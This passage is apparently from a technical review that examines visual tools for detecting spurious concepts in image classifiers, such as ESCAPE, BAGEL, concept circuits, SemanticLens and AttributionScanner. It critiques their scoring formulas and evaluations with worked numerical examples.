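To combine the rankings, Ahn and colleagues borrow a formula called FREX, short for "frequency and exclusivity", from text analysis. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, used it to choose words that describe a topic. A word that is common everywhere is a poor description of any one topic, and a word that belongs to one topic but hardly ever occurs isn't much better. In ESCAPE, images take the place of words and concepts the place of topics:

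combined score = 1 ÷ (*w* ÷ *E* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *R*)

*E* is the image's percentile in the exclusive ranking, *R* is its percentile in the raw ranking, and *w* is the weight on exclusivity. A higher percentile means a stronger association. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which Airoldi and Bischof chose because it stays close to the lower value, so a high rank on one measure can't make up for a low rank on the other.

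Airoldi and Bischof set *w* to 0.5 by default. Ahn and colleagues set it to 0.2, which makes the raw ranking matter much more. An image with percentiles of 0.9 for exclusivity and 0.5 for raw association scores 1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.9 + 0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.55. With the percentiles reversed, it scores about 0.78. At the default weight, both images would score about 0.64.

Exclusivity still matters despite the weight, because a very low value sharply lowers the harmonic mean. In the original version, every word has an exclusivity value for every topic. In ESCAPE, an image has an exclusive rank only under its top concept, and the published steps don't specify what value to use under the others. Suppose the system used 0.05. The image of the dog with its owner might be at the 95th percentile of the raw ranking for "person", but its combined score would be 0.21 because it scored slightly higher for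 "grass" (0.60) than for "person" (0.55). An exclusivity value of zero would make the combined score zero.

In a large randomised experiment with online workers, Airoldi and Bischof found that FREX produced more interpretable topic summaries than word frequency did, but this is evidence about words, not images. Ahn and colleagues compared the combined score with the raw one by using each to retrieve misclassified images in four settings: the skewed and original cat and dog data, PASCAL VOC, and a collection of celebrity portraits. They measured precision, the share of images that correctly matched the concept, among the five and ten highest-ranked images. They report that the combined score did better overall.

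This supports using the score to pick example images. It supports the plot less strongly, because the plot's horizontal axis adds up the scores of all the training images in both classes, including the many that don't contain the concept. A ranking could be excellent in its top ten and still be close to random further down. The test also compared the method only with ESCAPE's own raw score, so it doesn't show how the method compares with a trained probe.

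### From image scores to a horizontal position

Ahn and colleagues call the horizontal position the *between-class disparity*. It is the sum of the combined scores over the training images of one class, minus the sum over the other:

disparity = (sum of combined scores for dogs) − (sum of combined scores for cats)

A positive value places the concept on the dog side and a negative one on the cat side.

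The problem with this formula is that its sums depend on class size. If 200 dogs and 100 cats all score 0.5 for some concept, the concept is neutral, but its disparity is 100 − 50 = 50, which puts it on the dog side. A difference of averages would be zero.

WEAT, a common test for stereotypes in word vectors, avoids this problem. Like ESCAPE, it adds up cosine-based associations for two sets and subtracts one total from the other. However, WEAT requires the two sets of words to be the same size, and its effect size uses averages, divided by a standard deviation (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, 2024). ESCAPE's printed formula doesn't require sets of equal size or use this kind of normalised average.

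Unequal classes can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. For simplicity, set *w* to zero, so that the combined score is just the raw percentile. The difference between the average dog score and the average cat score then has a neat form:

average for dogs − average for cats = AUC − 0.5

Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dog image ranks above a randomly chosen cat image. Suppose a concept is associated with cats, so that a random cat outranks a random dog 70 percent of the time. With 200 dogs and 100 cats, the average normalised rank is 0.433 for dogs and 0.633 for cats. The difference of averages is −0.2, which correctly places the concept on the cat side. But the sums are 86.7 and 63.3, so the printed formula gives +23.3 and places it among the dog concepts. Cats would have to outrank dogs more than 87.5 percent of the time for the formula to place the concept on the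 cat side.

In this simplified case the concepts still appear in the right order, because the class sizes shift and stretch all the positions in the same way. A reader could trust that grass lies further towards dogs than cage does, but not that either is on the correct side of zero. The problem disappears if the classes are the same size or the software divides by the number of images. It can arise in skewed data, because removing cats on grass and dogs in cages leaves the classes equal only if the numbers happen to match or someone balances them afterwards.

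Even when the classes are balanced, the disparity on the horizontal axis mixes association in the data with decodability. ESCAPE compares the network's activations for dogs and cats with its activations for grass, late in a network that has learned to separate the two animals. If grass patches and dogs produce similar activations there, even a dog on a sofa could score fairly high for grass. Counting how often grass appears with dogs in a few hundred labelled images would be a useful check.

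### The vertical axis, the circles and the detail panel

Each concept appears on the plot as two vertically stacked circles, one for false positives and one for false negatives. The paper's account of its user study implies that "dog" is the positive class, so a false positive is a cat called a dog and a false negative is a dog called a cat. A circle's distance from the centre line represents the concept's influence on that kind of misclassification.

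The paper is inconsistent about which half of the plot shows false positives and which shows false negatives. It first describes the upper circle as false positives and the lower one as false negatives. It then reverses this for the axis, assigning the top half to influence on false negatives and the bottom half to influence on false positives, but switches back in the next sentence. One of the experts who tried the system described the two axes as positively associated, with dog concepts influencing misclassified cats. That fits false positives at the top and dogs on the right, so the rest of this report uses that reading.

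The size of each circle shows the number of images in that group of misclassifications. Taken literally, this number would be the same for every concept, since there is only one set of cats misclassified as dogs. The user could see which kind of misclassification is more common, but not which concept accounts for more of them.

Ahn and colleagues compute the influence with TCAV, using their average of patches as the concept vector. This avoids training a linear classifier many times, but that retraining also filtered out meaningless concepts. Without it, any handful of patches gets a position on the plot, even if they don't represent a meaningful concept.

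TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, which makes the vertical position harder to interpret. Unless the system rescales the scores, a concept with no consistent influence would have both circles about halfway out rather than at the centre. The difference between the two circles is probably more informative than the height of either one.

Selecting a concept opens a detail panel with two headings, "What did the model learn?" and "What did the model fail?" Each heading has bar charts for the classes and the images most strongly associated with the concept. The user can check whether the concept's name fits by looking at these images.

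DataRobot, a machine-learning software company, offers a similar chart for tables of data rather than images. It plots up to 100 columns by how much they differ between two groups, such as men and women, and by how important they are to the model. The columns have fixed meanings, unlike concept vectors, which have to be estimated.

### When both axes agree for the wrong reason

Both axes use the same concept vector, so a fault in the vector can move a concept along both at once. The two high values of a concept in the top right corner are therefore not independent evidence against it.

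The invented layer from the previous section, with one activation for dog ears and one for grass, shows how. The "dog" score depended only on the ears, but a skewed auditing dataset gave grass the vector (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1), and so a perfect TCAV score. Now suppose that grass is equally common with dogs and cats in the training images. After centring, the four kinds of image have these cosine similarities with the two vectors:

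| Image | Activations (ears, grass) | Correct vector (0, 1) | Skewed vector (0.8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Dog, no grass | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.71 | −0.11 |
| Cat on grass | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Cat, no grass | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.71 | −0.99 |

With the correct vector, dogs and cats both average zero. With the skewed one, dogs average 0.44 and cats −0.44, so grass also appears strongly associated with dogs on the horizontal axis. The plot would make grass look like a clear shortcut, even though grass has no association with dogs in the data and no effect on the output.

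ESCAPE's vectors should be less prone to this than vectors made from whole photographs, because a carefully cropped patch of grass won't include an animal's ears, although it could more easily include a paw or tail by accident.

### What two experts saw in grass, person and cage

Ahn and colleagues gave the system to two experts in predictive modelling, one with a background in statistics and the other in chemical engineering. The experts used it on the network trained on the skewed cat and dog photographs, so the correct answers were already known. In addition to the associations involving grass, people and cages, the researchers had skewed the data so that jeans and sky blue were associated with dogs, and red or pink objects with cats. The plot included concepts the experts had defined and others the researchers had supplied.

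Both experts immediately noticed that concepts leaning towards dogs, such as grass, tended to influence misclassified cats, and that the reverse was true of concepts leaning towards cats. Their example from the cat side was "black", at the far left of the plot. Black wasn't one of the planted concepts, so there is no ground truth to check it against. It may show how a missing association appears on the plot, since black would look like a cat concept if the training data had few black dogs.

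Grass was easy to judge. One of the experts opened its detail panel and found many pictures with grass, and a bar chart showing a stronger association with dogs than with cats. He decided that it was the most noticeable spurious association and the one to remove, partly because grass is a background. He had to recognise that himself, since the plot doesn't show it. Floppy ears could appear in the same corner of the plot, because they are associated with dogs and a cat with folded ears might well be mistaken for a dog.

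"Person" was less clear. The same expert's suspicion about skin and pale fur, mentioned in the first section, came from the map of images, where misclassified cats with people lay among dogs with yellow or white fur. He took the pale cats at the top of the detail panel as confirmation. But for skin to make the network classify a cat as a dog, the network would have to treat pale fur as evidence of a *dog*, and a list headed by pale cats does not clearly support that. A better test would have been to compare pale dogs with dark dogs, and pale cats with dark cats.

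The other expert had noticed misclassified dogs in cages and expected "cage" to push dogs towards the cat class. On the plot, however, "cage" had a similar influence for misclassified dogs and misclassified cats. One possible reason is that the striped and grid-like objects that turned up under "cage" included leashes, which were especially noticeable in the dog pictures. If the vector covers both cage bars, which are associated with cats, and leashes, which are associated with dogs, their effects could partly cancel out. A meaningless vector would also produce roughly equal influence in both directions.

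Ahn and colleagues conclude that the network had learned these objects as one consistent pattern. They may be right, but the images could also result from a vector that is too broad. Averaging a few patches of cage keeps whatever they share, mainly parallel lines, and the network might still distinguish cages from rugs using activations that the average obscures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spuriously correlated with a concept when it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. Lines are a borderline case, since most cages have them. One could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the cage in a photograph with a striped rug and checking whether the prediction changes.

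The cage result still counts in the system's favour. The researchers had deliberately linked cages with cats, and a user who saw only the label would have accepted that planted answer, but the panel of images showed that something else was involved. A controlled study, described under user studies below, tested whether people in general find more shortcuts with ESCAPE.

### Two classes and one concept at a time

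The plot compares two classes at a time, a limit Ahn and colleagues chose partly to avoid overwhelming the user. This works well for cats and dogs, but the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC form 190 pairs, and the user has to pick the promising ones from the confusion matrix.

A concept's position also depends on which two classes are compared. Ahn and colleagues describe a scenario in which a data scientist examined birds that the network had misclassified as aeroplanes. The correctly classified birds were in forests or trees, while the misclassified ones were by fences, cages or shelters with straight lines. She defined five concepts: grass, sky, cloud, straight lines, and red and blue stripes. When she compared birds with aeroplanes, all except grass leaned towards aeroplanes. When she compared aeroplanes with trains, the red and blue stripes leaned towards trains, because many of the trains had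 vivid designs that filled the picture and the stripes lean towards whichever of the two classes has more of them.

The plot also shows concepts one at a time, although a network can respond to combinations. Some users suspected combinations such as black fur with no person present, and Ahn and colleagues list such interactions as future work. If grass made cats look like dogs to the network only when no person was in the picture, the circle for grass would average over pictures with and without people and understate the problem in those without.

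Looking at one concept at a time can also hide why it is associated with a class. Suppose 80 of 100 dog photographs and 20 of 100 cat photographs are outdoors, and grass appears in half of the outdoor photographs of each animal and in none of the indoor ones. Grass then appears in 40 percent of the dog photographs and 10 percent of the cat photographs, but among outdoor photographs it is equally common for both animals. The network may have learned about daylight or distance from the camera rather than grass. *VISPUR* (2023) presents a visual tool that helps users look for confounders and for associations that appear only when subgroups are combined. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for relations between concepts inside the network by finding the concept that most influences a class and then measuring which others are active along with it.

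The last limit is that ESCAPE can slow down when it draws more than 15,000 visual elements, counting every test image and every segment. The CelebA test set from the first section, with 19,962 portraits, would exceed this even without any segments. Ahn and colleagues suggest hiding a random selection of correctly classified images and keeping all the misclassified ones. That would keep the failures visible, but it would also make them look more common than they are and leave fewer correct cases to compare them with. Rare correct cases, such as the few cats on grass that the network classified correctly, would be the easiest to lose.

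## Graphs, circuit plots and image panels

ESCAPE's plot compares two classes at a time, and someone has to define every concept first. Other tools show more of a network at once, using graphs that link classes to concepts, scatter plots of neurons, or panels of images. Their lines and axes stand for different measurements, some of which don't involve the network's output.

### BAGEL: links between classes and concepts

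Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, introduced BAGEL, an interactive graph whose lines link classes to concepts. Two numbers determine the colour of each link. The first comes from the data:

data share = (images of the class with the concept) ÷ (images of the class)

If a dataset has no concept labels, BAGEL gets them from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The second number comes from a probe, a logistic regression that BAGEL trains for each layer. BAGEL averages the probe's predicted probabilities over the images of the class:

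layer score = (sum of the probe's probabilities) ÷ (images of the class)

BAGEL compares both numbers with a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it:

| Link colour | Data share | Layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Green | At or above the threshold | At or above the threshold |
| Blue | At or above the threshold | Below |
| Red | Below | At or above the threshold |
| Light grey | Below | Below |

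The width of a link shows the concept's highest score at any layer, so a thick link in one layer's view may reflect a high score at another layer.

Suppose 80 of 100 husky photographs show snow, which gives a data share of 0.80. At some layer, the probe gives the snowy photographs an average probability of 0.90 and the others 0.15. The layer score is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the link between "husky" and "snow" is green. The green link shows that snow is decodable at that layer, but not that the network relies on it. If 80 of 100 wolf photographs also show snow and the probe does equally well on them, "wolf" gets an identical green link. Snow is then associated with neither class and can't help the network tell them apart.

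Without the probabilities for individual images, even the evidence that a concept can be decoded is incomplete. A probe that returned 0.75 for every husky, with or without snow, would produce the same link. This could happen if the layer encodes the animal well and the probe has learned only that huskies usually appear with snow.

The threshold also hides the size of an association. If snow appears with 95 percent of huskies and 55 percent of wolves, both data shares pass, though they differ by 40 points. If it appears with 51 percent of huskies and 49 percent of wolves, only the husky share passes, though the difference is only 2 points.

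Red links need the most careful interpretation. In a graph for a DenseNet121 network that separates huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red links. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the backgrounds. But their probes give images with a concept the same total weight as images without it. With this weighting, a probe that has learned nothing returns 0.5 for every image, which meets the threshold.

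A rare concept can therefore get a red link too easily. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each animal, and forest appears in 20 of the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. A balanced probe that recognised only the animal would give every wolf a probability of about 0.69 for forest. The link from "wolf" to "forest" would be red, which in BAGEL means that the model has a bias absent from the data. But the data do contain the association, and the probe has reproduced it on an inflated scale.

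### How well BAGEL recovers biases in the data

Chorna and colleagues tested BAGEL on eight network architectures and five datasets. For each dataset, they took the five concepts most skewed towards a class and measured recall, the share of these concepts that a method also ranked highly. They compared BAGEL with TCAV and a sparse autoencoder. One version of BAGEL (F1) compares the values after thresholding, and the other (JS, for Jensen–Shannon divergence) compares the probabilities themselves.

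The table averages their results over the eight architectures, using the best block of layers for each method. (The paper's own summary gives slightly different figures for the monuments and foxes.)

| Dataset | BAGEL, F1 | BAGEL, JS | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs and black cats | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Huskies and wolves | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
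| Monuments by style | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The paper concludes that BAGEL often outperforms TCAV, but their overall averages on the best block are nearly equal, at 0.78 for the F1 version of BAGEL and 0.79 for TCAV. BAGEL has a small advantage when the average covers all blocks (0.69 against 0.66). The all-block average matters in practice because an auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't pick the best block.

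Recall is also a strange way to judge an explanation of a network, because a method that ignored the network and listed the five most skewed concepts in the data would score 1.0. A method that correctly left out one of those concepts because the network had learned to ignore it would score lower. Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that a bias in the data may not affect the network's decisions, and that high recall doesn't make a method the best explanation.

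Most of the recovered concepts may not be spurious. The paper's list for huskies and wolves contains only features of the animals, such as bushy tails and yellow eyes, although its example graph also includes forests and mountains. If the recall test used that list, it measured how well each method recovers ordinary differences between the two animals.

### Concept circuits

BAGEL links each class directly to its concepts. A concept circuit also links concepts to one another, to show how a network might build later concepts from earlier ones. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis group image segments with similar activations at each layer, then use a version of TCAV to estimate how much each group contributes to groups in later layers. In their graph for "tow truck", the concepts with a strong influence on the class included the trucks and a mixed background of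 roads, trees, people and cars being towed. A reader still has to decide which of these are spurious, since a car being towed, for example, is surely a reasonable clue.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, a September 2026 paper by Chen, Li and Peng, turns a concept circuit into a plot for finding spurious concepts. It studies vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them through a series of layers. To find the concepts, the researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder approximates part of each layer's computation using a few active features from that layer and earlier ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one layer. Each transcoder feature reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction into each of several layers.

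The raw weight from an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* measures how well the directions that *s* writes match the direction that *t* reads:

*w*(*s* → *t*) = (**d**₁ + **d**₂ + …) · **e**

Here **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on are the directions that *s* writes into the layers between the two features, and **e** is the direction that *t* reads. If the **d** vectors add up to (0.6, 0.2) and **e** is (1, 0.5), the weight is 0.7.

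Two features can have a large raw weight even if they are almost never active together, because all the features write into the same shared activations. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply the weight by how often both are active:

edge weight = (share of cases in which *s* and *t* are both active) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

If the two features in the example are active together 10 percent of the time, the edge weight is 0.07.

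To examine a class, the researchers first find the feature with the most influence on that class's score. They then plot every feature that feeds into it by its global weight and by how often the two are active together in images of the class. These images come from ImageNet and two other collections, LVIS and Visual Genome, so that the result depends less on any one dataset. The plot separates three kinds of concept:

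- *Spurious* concepts have a high weight but are rarely active with the class.
- *Non-discriminative* concepts have a low weight but are often active with the class, perhaps because many classes share them.
- *Causal* concepts have a high weight and are often active with the class.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier research had found the same two associations, so the method can recover known cases. Two examples don't show how many of its other flags would be false alarms.

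The plot's two measurements also overlap, because the paper's edge weight already includes how often the features are active together. A feature with a raw weight of 2.0 that is active with the target 5 percent of the time gets an edge weight of 0.10, the same as a feature with a raw weight of 0.2 that is active with it half the time. If the plot uses these edge weights, a rare concept needs a very large raw weight to look important, so the method may miss rare shortcuts of moderate strength.

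### Does the network use the features in the circuit?

Chen, Li and Peng checked their circuits by ablation. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they took the ten upstream features with the highest edge weights, replaced each feature's activation with its average, and measured the change in accuracy. They ran this test on CLIP, on DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels) and on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels.

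| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten most often active with the target | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten with the highest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten with the highest edge weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Ablating the features chosen by edge weight cut CLIP's accuracy sharply, from 0.60 to 0.22, and reduced accuracy more than every alternative on all three networks. Random features are a weak comparison because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given image. The features most often active with the target are a fairer comparison, and ablating them reduced CLIP's accuracy only to 0.50. These results are good evidence that the edge weights identify features the networks use. Ablating random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so differences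 of a few points probably mean little.

However, the test provides little evidence about the spurious corner of the plot. The ten features with the highest edge weights presumably include many that belong to the class, such as the wheels of a freight car, and removing those should reduce accuracy. Testing the graffiti finding would require ablating graffiti alone, or painting graffiti onto another vehicle and checking whether "freight car" becomes more likely. A later section covers the same paper's experiment on a classifier trained on Waterbirds, which removes background features.

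The researchers acknowledge that transcoders only indirectly capture attention, which transformers use to combine information from different patches. They also note that a person still has to interpret the features and that the graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

### Why spurious concepts appear in different places

ESCAPE and the circuit plot seem to imply conflicting criteria for a spurious concept. Grass looks suspicious in ESCAPE because it is strongly associated with dogs, whereas graffiti looks suspicious in the circuit plot because it rarely appears with freight cars.

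The plots can both be right because they use different images. ESCAPE uses the training data, where the network could have learned the shortcut. The circuit plot uses a broader set of images, where the association should be weaker if it was only a coincidence in the training data. For example, grass might appear in 90 percent of the dog images in a skewed training set, but in only 15 percent of those in the broader set. If the network relies on grass, then grass should appear far towards the dog side in ESCAPE and among the rarely active concepts in the circuit plot.

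The circuit plot therefore depends on reference images that break the association, and collecting more images may not be enough. If the other collections also show tench in anglers' hands, as ImageNet mostly does, the angler concept will have a high weight and be active with the class most of the time, so it would appear as "causal" in the plot. The same would happen with any world-induced association, such as waterbirds and water. Even the bird feeder would move towards "causal" if most reference images came from people's gardens.

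A relevant concept can also be mistaken for a spurious one. A peacock's spread tail is an excellent clue to the species, but if most photographs show the tail folded, a feature for the spread tail would look spurious. Neither plot can replace human judgement about whether a concept is relevant to the task.

### SemanticLens: neurons compared with lists of valid and spurious concepts

With SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), the user first lists the valid and spurious concepts for a class. For "ox", the valid list includes curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list includes palm trees, carts and Indian people (who often appear ploughing with oxen in the data).

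The tool then describes each neuron by collecting the image patches that activate it most and passing them through a CLIP-type model. This gives an average vector **u** for the neuron, in a space where text also has vectors. The neuron's alignment with the valid list is its best match on that list, after subtracting its similarity to an empty description:

valid alignment = max over valid concepts **c** of [similarity(**c**, **u**) − similarity(empty, **u**)]

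The tool calculates spurious alignment in the same way. In the scatter plot, each dot is a neuron, the two axes are valid and spurious alignment, and the dot's size shows the neuron's highest relevance to the class in the test images. Relevance estimates how much the neuron contributed to a prediction. A large dot with high spurious alignment and low valid alignment is a warning that the model may rely on a spurious concept. A large dot with low values on both axes represents something that neither list covers, so someone should look at its image patches.

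Each alignment is the maximum over a list of concepts, so adding a concept to the list can raise a neuron's alignment but never lower it. A user who lists thirty spurious concepts and three valid ones will make almost any network look worse. The labels also come from a second model, so a neuron may seem to detect palm trees when the network under audit is responding to something else in those patches.

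Dreyer and colleagues followed up the plot by generating pictures that contained only the suspect concepts and comparing the network's "ox" scores on these with its scores on real photographs of oxen. With palm trees, carts or Indian people alone, a random ox photograph scored higher than a random generated picture more than 98 percent of the time. With all three together, this fell to 91 percent, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for over half of the generated pictures. The concepts had noticeably more effect together than alone, and a plot with one dot per neuron can't show how they combine.

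They also examined 26 other ImageNet classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This suggests that such neurons are common, but they ran this kind of test only for the "ox" result.

Another experiment, on skin lesions, shows that a display can reveal the right concept without showing everything the network uses to represent it. In a network trained to detect melanoma, SemanticLens found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy on them by more than 20 percent. The remaining neurons probably carried information about redness, although the tool had not labelled them that way. Retraining with artificial versions of these artefacts worked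 much better than removing neurons.

### AttributionScanner: a mosaic of image groups

The displays so far start from concepts or neurons. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024), designed for image classifiers, starts from groups of images and needs no concept labels or text model.

The tool first uses GradCAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. It scales the heatmap to add up to 1 and uses it to weight the activations at each position:

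image vector = sum over positions of (heat × activations)

A simplified portrait might have only two positions, hair with activations (1, 0) and mouth with activations (0, 1). The image vector is (0.9, 0.1) if 90 percent of the heat is on the hair, and (0.1, 0.9) if 90 percent is on the mouth. Two very similar portraits can therefore end up in different groups if different regions contributed to the predictions.

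The tool then arranges the vectors on a flat map and divides the map into groups, adding more groups until the images within each are similar enough. Each group becomes a tile in a mosaic. To fill it, the tool starts with the average of the group's images and adjusts the pixels until the network's activations match the group's average vector. A tile that looks like strands of grey hair suggests that hair contributed to the predictions. The border of each tile can show the group's accuracy, the network's confidence or the estimated chance that the group involves a spurious correlation.

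To produce this estimate, the user marks at least one tile as "core" or "spurious", and an algorithm spreads the label to nearby points on the map. Xuan and colleagues point out that this method assumes core and spurious groups lie far apart. With many classes, as in ImageNet, two distant groups could both be core, because a model needs different features to recognise huskies and king penguins.

In one case study, machine-learning experts examined a grey-hair classifier with 98.03 percent accuracy. They found groups in which the heatmaps highlighted the mouth, eyes or background, and others in which the labels were wrong. For a group with only 72.41 percent accuracy, the tile showed colourful but unrecognisable patterns, and the experts learned from the individual heatmaps that the classifier was using backgrounds. In cases like this, the mosaic mainly helps users find which images to inspect.

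In the other case study, experts found groups of Waterbirds images in which the heatmaps highlighted water or land instead of the bird. They also found a group that the classifier handled well, whose birds looked very alike. The researchers asked the experts to treat the bias as unknown, but they already knew that Waterbirds has misleading backgrounds. The study therefore demonstrates the tool but doesn't test whether people can discover a shortcut with it.

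### What the AttributionScanner evaluation measured

To evaluate the findings, Xuan and colleagues retrained both classifiers after adding noise to the highlighted regions in the spurious groups. They then measured accuracy with noise over the spurious regions (*core accuracy*) and with noise over the relevant regions (*spurious accuracy*). A classifier that relies on relevant features should have a high core accuracy and a lower spurious accuracy. They combined the two into a *relative core sensitivity*:

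relative core sensitivity = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) ÷ (2 × min(α, 1 − α))

Here α is the average of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest gap possible with that average.

| Classifier | Accuracy without noise (%) | Core accuracy (%) | Spurious accuracy (%) | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair, original | 98.03 | 97.21 | 97.62 | 0.07 |
| Grey hair, groups marked by experts | 98.03 | 98.02 | 96.93 | 0.22 |
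| Grey hair, labels spread automatically | 98.08 | 98.16 | 96.02 | 0.37 |
| Waterbirds, original | 85.74 | 82.99 | 82.83 | 0.005 |
| Waterbirds, groups marked by experts | 89.57 | 86.41 | 79.82 | 0.20 |
| Waterbirds, labels spread automatically | 90.41 | 87.41 | 77.90 | 0.27 |

The sensitivities in the last column can mislead, because a small gap produces a high sensitivity when both accuracies are close to 100 percent. The best grey-hair classifier has a gap of 2.1 points and a sensitivity of 0.37, while the best Waterbirds classifier has a gap of 9.5 points and a sensitivity of 0.27. For the original grey-hair classifier, the formula gives −0.08 rather than the reported 0.07, because its core accuracy was the lower of the two. Accuracy is also a poor measure for grey hair, because a classifier that always answered "not grey" would be right about most portraits.

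The most convincing result is the rise in accuracy on Waterbirds without noise, from 85.74 to 90.41 percent. The test set is balanced, so a classifier that relies less on backgrounds should do better on it. The noise tests are less independent, because the classifiers were retrained on images with similar noise. Worst-group accuracy would have been a more direct measure of reliance on backgrounds.

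Xuan and colleagues also collected ratings from ten machine-learning experts. Eight strongly agreed that the system helped them validate models, but the study did not compare it with any other tool.

Heatmaps work best when a shortcut has a fixed location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) maps the regions that contribute most to its measure of shortcut learning. For hair classifiers trained on CelebA, the maps highlighted the lower part of the face when the correlation with gender was strong and moved towards the hair as the correlation weakened. For chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were more spread out. A heatmap also can't show which property is involved, since heat on the mouth could come from lipstick, a beard or a smile.

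### ConceptExplainer and ConceptTracer

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) lets people without expertise in deep learning browse automatically extracted concepts. It covers 1,211 concepts that ACE extracted from 143 ImageNet classes, and gives each concept a TCAV score. A map shows each concept as a hexagon and places similar concepts together. Each class also has a card that shows its concepts as dots, positioned horizontally by TCAV score. Lines connect similar concepts on different cards. Another panel shows each concept's influence on individual images.

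The lines can reveal unexpected overlaps, such as stripes shared by zebras and lionfish. In another of the paper's examples, a network misclassified some zebras as llamas in pictures where the zebras were tiny and most of the image was grass and sky. A dot on the far right marks a concept with a consistent influence but, as with any TCAV score, not necessarily a large one. Huang and colleagues tested the tool with ten non-experts, who mostly found it easy to use but could not make sense of some of the automatic concepts. The study did not measure whether they could find shortcuts.

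ConceptTracer works with single neurons and concepts that someone has already labelled. In its plot, which Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, describe, each point is a pair of one neuron and one concept. *Saliency* is the mutual information between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, which measures how much the neuron's activation tells you about whether the concept is present. *Selectivity* is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

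selectivity = (saliency for this concept) ÷ (sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts)

If a neuron has a saliency of 0.30 for heart failure and 0.10 for each of two other conditions, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.60. Adding four more conditions at 0.10 each reduces this to 0.33, although the neuron is the same. The tool compares saliency and selectivity with the values obtained after shuffling the concept labels, and by default shows only neuron-concept pairs that score above chance.

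Knauer and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using emergency-department records and diagnostic codes as concepts. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The significant pairs formed two clusters, one for broad diagnoses and one for specific ones, mainly because the total was divided among only 24 broad concepts but hundreds of specific ones. The plot shows how well concepts can be decoded from single neurons, but it gives no information about the network's output. The researchers leave detecting biases to future work.

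### What the axes mean, side by side

| Display | What one mark represents | What position, colour or size shows | Does it use the network's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCAPE | A concept | Association with one of two classes; TCAV score on misclassified images | Yes, through derivatives |
| BAGEL | A class and a concept | Whether the data share and the average probe output pass a threshold | No |
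| Circuit plot | A feature | Weight towards the class's main feature; how often the two are active together | Partly, to choose the main feature |
| SemanticLens | A neuron | Similarity to valid and spurious descriptions; relevance as size | Yes, for the size |
| AttributionScanner | A group of images | Similarity of the highlighted content; accuracy or estimated spuriousness as colour | Yes, through heatmaps |
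| ConceptExplainer | A concept for one class | TCAV score; links to similar concepts | Yes, through derivatives |
| ConceptTracer | A neuron and a concept | Saliency and selectivity | No |

To see why the last column matters, imagine two networks trained on the same photographs, with grass behind 90 percent of the dogs and 10 percent of the cats. Both encode grass equally well at some layer, but only the first uses it to recognise dogs. BAGEL would draw the same green link between "dog" and "grass" for both networks at that layer. ConceptTracer would also plot its points in the same places for both networks if the same neurons encoded grass in each.

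ESCAPE would probably place grass on the dog side for both networks, but higher up for the first, provided the concept vector for grass didn't also contain dogs. In SemanticLens, a grass neuron should have a larger dot in the first network. AttributionScanner's heatmaps should fall on the lawn in the first network and on the animal in the second. These differences all depend on estimates of what contributed to the output, so an auditor would still need to test the networks directly by replacing the grass.

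## Experiments with planted shortcuts

To check whether a method finds shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. They usually plant a shortcut themselves by adding an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and training a network on the altered dataset. A good method should flag the tag for this network, but not for a second network trained on the original images.

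After adding the artefact, experimenters have to confirm that the network relies on it, because a network can ignore an association in its training data, as one of the PASCAL VOC models did with the horse tags. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) checks this for sound recordings by running the same network on two test sets, only one of which contains the planted sound. The recordings of all other classes are identical in both sets, so any difference in performance must come from the planted sound. By the paper's criterion, an explanation should identify that sound only if the network learned to use it.

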